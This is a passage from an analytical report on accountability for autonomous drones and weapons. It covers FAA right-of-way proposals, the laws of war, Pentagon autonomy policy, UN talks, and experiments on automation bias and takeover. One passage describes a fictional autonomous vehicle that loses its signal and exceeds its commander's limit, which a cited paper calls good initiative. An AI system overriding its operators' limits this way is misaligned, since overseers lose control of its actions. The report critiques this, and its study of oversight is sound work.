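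Those are the central questions under Part 108, and the coordinator may have a good defence if twelve drones were more than anyone could watch. The investigator would also ask why the drone waited for her. If its software was supposed to give way automatically, the failure may be the manufacturer's, and the staffing may have made no difference to this flight. Under the EU rules, both the individual and the company would be in breach, though this does little to protect the coordinator from the consequences of a colleague's absence.

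Now suppose the aircraft was not broadcasting its position, so that no warning sounded. Part 107 and the EU regulation still require the drone to keep out of the way. The proposed Part 108 would reverse the duty. According to FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice asking for more comments, the drone would have right of way unless:

- the crewed aircraft is broadcasting its position, using a transmitter called ADS-B Out or an approved alternative;
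- the two are in Class B or C airspace, the controlled airspace around busy airports;
- the crewed aircraft is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport; or
- they are over a Category 5 area, the most densely populated kind.

None of these exceptions covers a crop-spraying aircraft at work over farmland, so its pilot would have to give way to the drone. If he can make out something so small at 300 metres, he has five seconds to recognise it and turn while flying close to the ground. If he failed to give way, he would be in breach of the rule, while the drone company might not have breached any rule.

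### Objections from pilots and the replies

The right-of-way change drew the most comment, with more than half of the about 3,100 comments the FAA counted on the proposal discussing it. *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025), from the agricultural pilots' association NAAA, warned that many of the provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". Other aviation groups were more favorable. *FAA proposes rules for drone BVLOS operations* (2025), from the helicopter industry group Vertical Aviation International, called the proposal "a significant regulatory step", and NBAA commended the FAA for issuing it. Equipment probably explains part of the difference. Business jets routinely use airspace where ADS-B Out is compulsory, while a crop sprayer can operate entirely outside it.

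Commenters also said that the rule would be confusing because right of way would change from place to place. A pilot without a transmitter could have right of way over a dense suburb, lose it a few minutes later over fields, and regain it on the approach to a small airstrip. The pilot would have to know how the FAA had classified the population below, which no one can judge from a cockpit.

The FAA's proposed detection requirements don't fully match its list of exceptions, either. Drones would have to be able to detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting, but only in Class B and C airspace and over Category 5 areas. At a rural heliport, a drone would have to give way to a landing helicopter that isn't broadcasting, but it wouldn't have to be able to detect it. A duty that the machine can't perform fails the tracking condition, even if the rule assigns it clearly.

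The FAA considered requiring ADS-B Out for all crewed aircraft below 500 feet but decided against it because of the cost and burden. Many commenters favoured cheaper, portable transmitters, and some thought compulsory transmitters were the only workable protection at low altitude. A smaller group replied that drone companies should pay more of the cost of joining airspace that others already use, and should fit their drones with sensors. The FAA remarked that this group had not offered a solution to the practical problems with detection technology, which other commenters had called unproven and prohibitively expensive.

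The drone industry was also divided at two listening sessions on 6 January 2026. Manufacturers and trade bodies generally supported transmitters but disagreed about which kind. Some participants wanted to require drones to detect other aircraft, while others wanted the FAA to set a performance standard and let them choose the technology. AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* reported that the agency reopened comments on these subjects three weeks later, until 11 February. The agency had earlier refused to extend the original period, citing a deadline in an executive order, according to Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026).

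Among other questions, it asked whether a portable transmitter can alert the pilot when it stops working. If the transmitter failed without warning, the pilot would lose right of way without knowing it, and the aircraft would not appear on the drone company's screen.

AVweb reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. This finding supports the pilots' worry about collisions but doesn't settle who should give way.

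The pilots have the stronger argument, at least until transmitters are cheap and reliable enough for almost everyone to carry. A company can test a drone's sensors before it flies and improve them across the fleet afterwards, but nobody can do much to help a pilot spot a small drone from farther away. The proposal otherwise moves duties from individuals to organisations, but here it gives one to an individual who doesn't work for the drone company and may not know that its drones are there. The EU puts a similar burden on crewed aircraft only within U-space, airspace that a country has set aside for managed drone traffic. There, pilots without an air traffic control service must make themselves electronically visible, but drones still have to avoid them.

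## Military law and doctrine on who decides an attack

The laws of war place duties on the people who decide to attack, whatever weapon they use. With an autonomous weapon, it can be hard to say which decision counts as the decision to attack. Suppose an officer decides to launch a drone programmed to destroy any tank it finds in a certain valley. When it finds one 50 minutes later, it attacks without anyone having decided to attack that particular tank.

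Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, lists the precautions owed by "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military;
- take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians;
- refrain from any attack that may be expected to harm civilians excessively compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

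Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. When Britain joined the treaty, it said that "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. It added that the duty to cancel binds only people who have the authority to do so and for whom it is practically possible. The United States has not joined, but its military manual also requires feasible precautions and assigns these duties to persons, not to weapons.

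Article 57 doesn't require a person to approve each shot. The officer can't look at the tank in advance, so she has to verify instead that the drone can tell tanks from tractors and that civilians have left the valley. If refugees enter the valley at half past twelve and she has no way to reach the drone, she breaks no duty at that moment. But she chose a weapon she couldn't recall, and an investigator can ask whether a safer one was available. Article 57 therefore works much like the tracing condition, since whether she complied can depend on a choice she made before the strike.

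This depends on what counts as one attack. The treaty defines attacks only as acts of violence against the adversary. If the drone's whole hour over the valley is one attack, the officer decided on it. If each strike is a separate attack, nobody decided on the one that destroyed the tank, and nobody holds the duties. A commander who wants to rely on the first reading has good reason to limit how long the drone operates and how large an area it covers.

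### Why command responsibility fits badly

People often say that the commander remains responsible for whatever an autonomous weapon does. In criminal law, "command responsibility" has a narrower meaning. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, makes a commander guilty of crimes that her forces commit if she fails to control them properly. A prosecutor has to prove every element:

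| Element | With human soldiers | With an autonomous weapon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The accused is a military commander, or acts as one | Usually easy to show | Just as easy |
| She had effective command and control over the forces | She could give orders and enforce them | "Forces" ordinarily means people, and a drone is equipment |
| The forces committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction | A soldier shot prisoners on purpose | The drone has no intent, so it commits no crime |
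| She knew, or should have known, that they were committing or about to commit such crimes | She had reports of earlier shootings | She may know the error rate, but errors are not crimes |
| She failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them for prosecution | She ignored the reports | She could ground the drones, but there is nobody to prosecute |
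| The crimes resulted from her failure to exercise proper control | Discipline had collapsed | There is no crime to connect to the failure |

The case fails at the third element, and the later elements depend on it. Command responsibility still applies if a person misuses the weapon. If a drone crew deliberately sends its aircraft to attack a market, and their commander knows of the plan and does nothing, the crew has committed a crime and the commander can be guilty under Article 28. But command responsibility doesn't cover the situation that worried Sparrow, where everyone gave lawful orders and the machine killed the wrong people.

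### Reckless deployment and the responsibility of states

A prosecutor can instead charge the commander with a crime of her own. The difficulty then is her state of mind. The Rome Statute generally requires that a person mean to cause a result or be aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. In the Bemba case in 2009, judges of the International Criminal Court held that recklessness is not enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had taken a broader view in 2003, when it convicted General Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo and held that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes attacking them recklessly.

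With the targeting system that gets one icon in ten wrong, a commander who orders one strike takes a serious risk, but she is not aware that the strike will hit civilians. If she orders eighty, and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are correct is about one in 4,600. She is then practically certain that some strikes will hit the wrong people. A prosecutor could argue that this awareness is enough, but would still have to show that she directed the attacks against civilians, even though she was aiming at soldiers.

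National law may be more useful. American military law, for example, punishes dereliction of duty and manslaughter through culpable negligence, neither of which requires intent to kill. These charges match the fault more closely than a charge of murdering civilians would. But they depend on the military being willing to prosecute its own officers for fielding a weapon too early.

States are responsible for what their armed forces do, even when soldiers exceed their orders. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that violates the protocol to pay compensation where the case demands it. Nobody has to identify a guilty individual first, but there has to be a violation, and Article 57 requires only feasible precautions. If the attackers took those precautions and a drone still hit a bus, the state may owe nothing. Governments could close this gap by agreeing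 to pay regardless of fault, as they did in a 1972 convention for damage that falling space objects cause on the ground. Victims would also need somewhere to bring claims, since international courts can usually hear such cases only if the state consents.

### What the American directive requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the weapon's use of force.

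The directive sets out how officials can approve autonomous weapons, which by its definition don't need a person to approve each target. Its requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment is therefore not a human-in-the-loop rule, although many people read it as one. The directive also doesn't fix when the judgment has to happen. An officer can exercise judgment by choosing where and for how long to send a weapon, and the appropriate level for a ship's defence against missiles may be very low at the moment of firing.

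The directive controls autonomous weapons mostly before they are used. Developers must test them in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander and operator intended, and if it can't, it must break off or request more input. Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. In this report's terms, the directive prescribes a supervisory architecture. The reviews are an important part of it, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive them when there is an urgent military need.

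### The 2026 changes in Washington

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, but did not publish, a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how the American armed forces decide what to fire at. Bloomberg reviewed the document in June, and its story, carried by NDTV, quotes a new chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter describes current systems as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates actions, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

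A person who only monitors actions that the AI initiates is on the loop, and a completely autonomous system may have nobody on the loop. The doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. Commanders remain responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area and for obeying the law of war. These duties mostly concern infrastructural command.

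When Bloomberg asked about this, a Pentagon official replied that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies do not select or strike targets autonomously. The reply and the doctrine can both be true, because the official was describing the present and the doctrine describes a possible future. But "critical operational decisions" might mean each strike or only the decision to begin a campaign. American warships have long carried defences that can fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot, so the official's claim about autonomous targeting is true only if those defences don't count as AI.

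According to the same story, a presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. The deadline passed in September, and a news search in early December 2026 found no report of a revised directive. This is weak evidence that the directive has not been revised, since the press did not report the targeting doctrine until about two months after its approval.

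Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants a new four-star command for unmanned systems to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The mission statement she quotes covers cost, scale and combat power, but not who decides whether to attack.

### The UN talks and the change of wording

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The discussions first centred on "meaningful human control", though the United States preferred its own wording about judgment. In 2019 the treaty's expert group agreed on guiding principles that avoided both phrases. Under these principles, humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability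 cannot pass to machines. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group has since moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

The new phrase combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", the term campaigners prefer. A military can also satisfy it more easily without approving each strike, because a commander can exercise judgement well before an attack and "context-appropriate" allows the amount of control to vary. A government could cite the phrase to support requiring a person to approve every missile launch, or to support relying on a careful briefing the night before.

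The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants firmer limits, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed in 2021 to restrict the kinds of target, the area, the duration and the situations of use, and to require effective human supervision, with the means to intervene and switch the weapon off in time. For attacks on objects such as tanks, it therefore asks for a human on the loop and strict operating limits, but not for a person to approve each strike. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that no weapon should put hostilities beyond the limits of human control (ICRC, 2026).

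The treaty's Seventh Review Conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. The expert group had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument but left its legal nature open, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. China's position is harder to place because it publicly supported a ban in 2018 but attached criteria that Hepworth and colleagues call technologically and logically implausible.

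Decisions under the treaty need the consensus of its 128 parties, so any one party can block an agreement (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The parties agreed to give the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

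Supporters of a treaty have enough votes to pursue one outside the consensus process. In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. Governments left the consensus process to write the treaties that banned landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Those treaties bind only the states that joined them, which do not include the United States or Russia.

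### Three ways to move the decision earlier

If people don't approve each strike, they need to make some other decision that is deliberate enough to make them responsible for the strikes. Devitt, Hepworth and colleagues, and Carey each propose one.

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, takes her model from hospitals. In an advance care directive, a patient records which treatments she would accept if she later became unable to decide. Devitt proposes that a commander sign a similar "advance control directive" before sending out an autonomous system that may act too fast, too slowly or in too many places at once for a person to follow. It would contain:

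1. a description of the system, including its vulnerabilities;
2. the terrain, weather and other conditions for which it is assured;
3. the missions it may carry out;
4. the legal obligations that apply;
5. the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk;
6. who is responsible for which functions, from the manufacturer to soldiers nearby;
7. safety procedures;
8. arrangements for recovering a damaged machine;
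9. the records it must keep for review.

Most of the work happens before the commander signs the directive. The commander, lawyers, engineers and operational experts run the mission in simulation, adjusting its speed to suit human attention. They would slow down a cyber defence that acts in milliseconds, so that they can examine each choice, and speed up an underwater patrol that lasts for weeks. The commander is responsible only if she decided freely, had the relevant facts and was capable of the judgment. Misleading or insufficient information undermines the directive, as it does a patient's consent.

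Devitt acknowledges a weakness in her model. Studies of advance care directives often find no link between the directives and the outcomes that matter, because illness changes quickly and patients can't foresee the choices they will face. She replies that machines can be restricted to a few functions that people have planned for properly. She argues that a justified weapon ought to have such a directive, without arguing that any particular weapon is justified.

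Hepworth and colleagues take the phrase "meaningful human command" from Devitt but base it on mission command, a practice that goes back to the Prussian army. A commander states the purpose, the desired result and the limits, and subordinates work out how to achieve that result. Hepworth and colleagues would treat a machine as one of those subordinates. Their fictional example is an unmanned ground vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. It offers the commander three routes, and she picks one through trees, tells it to put concealment before speed, and orders it to report with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a 7% detour. The vehicle requests guidance but has no signal, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour afterwards.

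Their case against meaningful human control depends on defining it narrowly, as direct oversight with the ability to intervene. The tracking and tracing conditions require neither. A vehicle could meet both conditions if it responds to its commander's reasons, and if the commander understands the vehicle and knows that she will have to answer for it. The two sides therefore disagree less than the change of name suggests.

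The third proposal comes from Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026). He thinks that the war in Ukraine has ended human approval as the main safeguard, because jamming cuts the operator's link and there are too many targets to review. He looks for decisions that commanders can still make at human speed, and finds an existing example in Aegis, the air-defence system on American and allied warships. An Aegis commander selects a "doctrine", a set of rules that fixes how much the system may do by itself against each kind of threat, and the system acts within those rules without her approving every interception.

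Carey gives three reasons why this isn't enough for attack drones. A ship has a large crew and moves slowly, while a swarm might need new settings from street to street. One flight can pass over a village, friendly troops and empty enemy ground, each of which calls for different rules. And a commander can't change a drone's settings in mid-flight if the enemy is jamming the link. He proposes attaching the rules to the map. Testers give each system a certified rating for each kind of task. Commanders divide the battlefield into cells, classify each one by risk, and set how much autonomy a given rating allows there and for how long. The drone carries the map and changes its behaviour when it enters a new cell or a set period ends. Armies already use "kill boxes" and no-fire areas, so the method is only partly new.

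### One map cell, from classification to inquiry

In a hypothetical example, a brigade's staff examine a one-square-kilometre cell of farmland at 18:00. The residents left three days ago and new aerial images show nobody there, so the staff classify the cell as low risk. The commander allows drones with the right certificate to attack armoured vehicles there between 02:00 and 06:00 without a person's approval. The next cell contains a clinic, so any strike there needs a person's approval.

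The boundary is only as reliable as the drone's navigation. If jamming of satellite signals adds three metres a minute to the drone's position error, for example, and the cell tolerates 60 metres, then after 20 minutes the drone has to return to its most restricted mode, in which it can't attack.

At 05:10 a drone destroys a tractor and kills two farmers who had come back for their cattle. Carey lists three questions for an investigation: whether the classification was correct, whether the weapon had earned its certificate honestly, and whether the designation suited the operational need. The inquiry finds something wrong under each:

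| Question | Finding | Who answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Was the cell correctly classified? | At 23:00 a liaison officer logged a report that families were returning, but the map staff never received it | The officer in charge of passing on reports, and the commander who opened the cell on eight-hour-old images |
| Was the certificate sound? | The trials included tanks and lorries but no farm machinery | The testers, and whoever accepted their results |
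| Did the designation suit the need? | The brigade expected enemy vehicles only until 03:00 and left the cell open for three more hours | The commander |

A lawyer could argue from these findings that the brigade violated Article 57, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. The state would then be responsible and might owe compensation. Article 28 would probably not apply, because none of the commander's subordinates committed a crime. She also did not intend to attack civilians. A national court-martial might convict her of dereliction of duty. The long window would be the strongest evidence against her, because the drone could not have fired at 05:10 if the cell had closed at 03:00.

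The inquiry might find no fault if the farmers had instead arrived unseen at 04:00, the trials had included tractors, and the brigade had needed the whole four hours. The commander would still have to explain her choices, but nobody would deserve blame.

If the drone had been sending live video, however, a person might have recognised the tractor. Where a working link gives someone time to look, human approval can be a feasible precaution, and Article 57 would then be a reason to require it. Carey accepts that fibre-optic cables, which an enemy can't jam, still make approval possible in some places. His map is more persuasive as a safeguard where the link fails than as a general replacement for looking at the target.

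### Objections and replies

People move, so a classification may be wrong soon after someone makes it. Carey replies that every cell's classification expires, after which the drone becomes more restricted. Shorter windows reduce the danger but create more work. Suppose a brigade has 200 low-risk cells, and the chance that civilians enter each one is 2% an hour. With four-hour windows, civilians will have entered about 16 cells by the end. With half-hour windows the number falls to two, but the staff must renew 400 classifications an hour. One officer doing this alone would have nine seconds for each, which is hardly better than the five seconds available to the man with the red icon.

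Carey expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells and would let it draft the maps, as long as a human makes the final decision. He argues that commanders can choose cells large enough to leave themselves time to think, which is true, but larger cells are more likely to contain people. An officer who approves machine-drafted maps may also trust the machine too much (automation bias), and her mistake affects every strike in the cell. The brigade could employ more officers, so the method's safety depends partly on staffing, as it does for the drone companies.

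Another objection is that a commander's intentions may not translate into limits that a machine can follow. Hepworth and colleagues agree that this is unsolved. Researchers have mostly measured how well people understand machines, and have not defined what it would mean for a machine to understand a mission. Hepworth and colleagues propose joint training, certification before the operation, and a "back brief" in which the machine repeats the mission and its main constraints. A back brief would catch a misheard order, but wouldn't reveal that the machine classifies some tractors as armoured vehicles. They also rate most principles of mission command as more applicable to machines than Robert Bunker did in an earlier assessment, but they rely heavily on their own fictional example, in which the vehicle behaves as they need it to.

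That example also shows why the translation matters more for weapons. When the vehicle lost its signal, it switched to a less restricted mode and exceeded the commander's limit, which the paper presents as good initiative. This may be right for an ambulance, since stopping could kill the patient, but a weapon that did the same might attack outside its permitted area because it had lost contact. Carey's drones become more restricted when their permission runs out, and Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon that can't stay within its limits to break off or seek input. Meaningful human command requires the same rule for weapons, even if some missions fail as a result.

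Carey mostly avoids the need to translate intentions by using only place, time and type of target. He argues that distinguishing civilians and judging whether harm is excessive depend largely on the surroundings. But the law protects a crew that has climbed out of its tank with raised hands, and no map can show that surrender in advance. Restricting autonomous attacks to vehicles and equipment, as the Red Cross wants, would reduce this problem but not remove it, because there are usually people inside.

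Commanders may also lack the knowledge to judge a certificate. The officer in the farmland case would have had to read the test file and notice that it contained no tractors. Devitt would address this by training commanders to use the system in simulation, reason about probabilities, and know the conditions in which it stops. Senior officers would need only a summary of the main decision points, but would accept ultimate responsibility for deployment. Carey says that certification will never be perfect and that armies already live with similar problems.

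Training would help, but few commanders will be able to audit a neural network. A commander can reasonably ask which objects, weather and deceptions the trials covered, and refuse to use the weapon outside those conditions. If the certificate misled her, Devitt's test implies that her responsibility is reduced, and the inquiry should turn to the people who issued it. They usually work for the same government that wants the weapon in service. Additional Protocol I requires states to review the legality of new weapons, but not to publish the reviews or let outsiders check them.

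## Experiments on what approvers and supervisors can do

The human-in-the-loop model depends on an approver who can recognise a bad recommendation in the time she has. The supervisory model often depends on someone who can watch a machine, take over from it or keep track of a whole fleet. Psychologists and engineers have tested these abilities one at a time, mostly in simulators, laboratories and online surveys.

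### Recognising bad advice

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias in the 1990s. It leads people to make errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for errors of the first kind in a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide from a picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Each person did five practice rounds and then ten real ones. In the real rounds, part of the aircraft was hidden and participants had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

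People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology.

But changing an answer isn't always a mistake, since half the advice was correct. The participants also found the task very hard, and in practice they got an average of 2.65 aircraft right out of five, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who can barely do a task has good reason to take advice, so the experiment is better evidence about who takes a machine's advice than about how well a competent approver catches its errors.

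*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a follow-up, deals with some of this. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the original survey who had been to university. It concentrated on the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. After adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, it estimated that civilians followed the AI's wrong advice 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%.

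West Point teaches its cadets about AI, which may have helped them. But they weren't randomly assigned to West Point, so other differences could also explain their results. The cadets were much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52%, and they took the survey three years later. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved the training was responsible.

The cadets paid more attention than the civilians to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible if the description is true, but it also means that a misleading certificate might harm a trained officer's judgement more than a civilian's.

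Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is hard to interpret because it seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer. With five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, the 702 civilians would have had about 1,560 trials with AI advice, close to the 1,592 that the paper counts. If so, someone who answered correctly, received the same answer from the AI and kept her answer would count as rejecting the advice.

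The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work. Many approval screens also make refusing more work than approving, because approving takes one click and refusing means filling in a form. A company could easily remove the difference by asking for a short reason in both cases.

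How much expertise protects people from automation bias is less clear. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four studies without it used experts doing tasks like their own work. Five of the other nine used paid online workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answers. Among those nine, the bias was much weaker in studies that used experts on realistic tasks.

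*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) measured how much evidence people want before they say yes. A recommendation from an AI lowered that threshold as much for experts as for novices, although the experts remained better at telling good cases from bad. An expert may therefore make few mistakes overall and still approve doubtful cases that she would have refused without the AI's recommendation.

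### Thirty seconds for each decision

An approver who receives 120 recommendations an hour has 30 seconds for each. If opening the file and recording the decision each take five seconds, she has 20 seconds left to think.

Even this assumes that recommendations arrive at regular intervals. Suppose they arrive at random and each takes her exactly 25 seconds. She is then busy for 83% of the hour, and by a standard queueing calculation, a case waits about a minute on average before she looks at it. If each takes 27 seconds, the average wait is two minutes. A parcel drone can hover that long, but a targeting team may lose the vehicle it was tracking. An approver who sees the queue growing will probably start to check less.

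If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, the approver sees six wrong ones an hour. She would approve about one of them every hour at the civilians' rate in the aircraft experiment, and one every two hours at the cadets' rate. These rates come from a game with pictures of aircraft, so they aren't a sound basis for staffing a control room, but they show how a small chance of error adds up over a shift. With four approvers instead of one, each would have two minutes per case.

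The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure increases automation bias and leads people to catch fewer errors. In the experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, people followed an AI about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds allowed less time, but they also showed less of the aircraft and always came after the easier ones, so the effect of time alone is unknown.

Rosbach and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, varied time pressure more directly. They had 28 pathology specialists estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with an AI. Wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate in 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make this more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), also about pathology, notes that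 earlier studies found conflicting effects of time pressure and suggests that the effect depends on the task.

One likely reason is that extra time helps only if there is something to check. A pathologist can use an extra minute to count more cells, but the man with the red icon would have had only the same icon to look at.

### Watching for rare problems

A person who watches a system and can veto its actions has a different difficulty, which is that nothing happens for most of the shift. In the classic experiment, which Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people spent two hours watching a pointer move round a dial in small, regular steps and reported whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They caught about 85% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and fewer than 75% after that.

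Researchers call this the vigilance decrement. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe it as one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but say its cause is still disputed after more than 75 years. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* describes one family of theories, in which watching is so demanding that it uses up a person's attention. In other theories, watching is so dull that her mind wanders. The first explanation suggests shorter shifts, and the second suggests giving her more to do.

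A watcher may also miss more problems for either of two reasons that call for different remedies. Her ability to tell a problem from normal operation may have declined, or she may have become more reluctant to raise an alarm. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, explain that researchers have used signal detection theory to separate these since the early 1960s. The theory combines the share of real problems that she catches, *H*, with the share of normal events that she wrongly flags, *F*, into a measure of ability:

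*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *z* turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. For someone watching drone landings, invented figures might look like this:

| | Dangerous landings caught | Normal landings flagged | *d′* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half-hour | 84% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Later, if she is more reluctant to act | 69% | 7% | 2.0 |
| Later, if she is less able to tell them apart | 69% | 16% | 1.5 |

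Her manager would see the same fall from 84% to 69% in both later cases. In the first, she can still judge a landing as well as before, and the company might help by telling her it won't count unnecessary aborts against her. In the second, she needs a rest or a better display.

Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, argue that many experiments can't tell these cases apart, because participants raise so few false alarms that *F* is hard to measure. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites the view that reluctance explains much of the decline. If that is right, some of what looks like inattention is a reasonable response to an employer who complains about every late parcel. A drone company could check by recording unnecessary aborts as well as missed faults, and comparing both at the start and end of a shift.

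### Taking over a moving car

Drivers of level 3 cars have to take over when asked. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. On average, drivers took 2.72 seconds to brake, steer or press a button after a warning or a hazard.

Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across test conditions. Drivers holding a phone or tablet took 1.33 seconds longer, while those facing their second takeover in an experiment were a second faster. Drivers also took longer when they had more time available. Takeover time is therefore an incomplete measure of how well a driver takes over, because a slow driver may have checked her mirrors first and a fast one may swerve violently.

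Some drivers take much longer than the average of 2.72 seconds, so a three-second warning may not be enough. An earlier study by Eriksson and Stanton recorded takeover times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when there was no emergency. The slowest of those drivers would have missed the ten-second deadline in the Leeds example by more than 15 seconds. Some people in simulator studies never responded and are not counted in the averages. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against using their results to decide what handover period is safe.

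Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and concluded that drivers differ too much for any fixed warning time to suit them all. A short warning makes people overreact. If the warning comes very early, the driver may see nothing wrong ahead and dismiss it as a false alarm. They propose that the car predict how long the particular driver will need to take control and add a margin. For example, if a driver is holding a phone in heavy traffic, the car might predict that she needs five seconds and ask her nine seconds before she must take over.

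This proposal is promising for ordinary delays. The prediction will be worst for unusual drivers, such as one who has fainted, and a car can't add a margin if it detects the problem too late. The car must still be able to stop by itself, as British law will require. The proposal also needs testing on roads. Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used real cars. Liang and colleagues calculate a much shorter average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported, but the drivers were probably test drivers paid to watch the road.

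Evidence is now much better for level 2 cars, whose drivers often step in without a warning. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. They removed planned takeovers, such as those for turning at a junction, and studied 6,206 in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another car. In about two-thirds of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system switched off.

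The next measure was time to collision, which is the gap to the car in front divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A 30-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second gives three seconds. In 2,031 events, the gap was still closing when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. When drivers braked, it reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

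A gap keeps closing until the brakes have had time to work, so this doesn't mean that the drivers did badly. But a system that stops helping as soon as the driver touches the pedal leaves her without support at the most dangerous moment. A manufacturer could keep emergency braking ready for the next few seconds. The recordings contain only takeovers, so they can't show how often drivers fail to step in. Many also came from volunteers using openpilot, a driver-assistance system popular with enthusiasts, who may know their cars' weaknesses better than most drivers do.

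### How many machines one person can supervise

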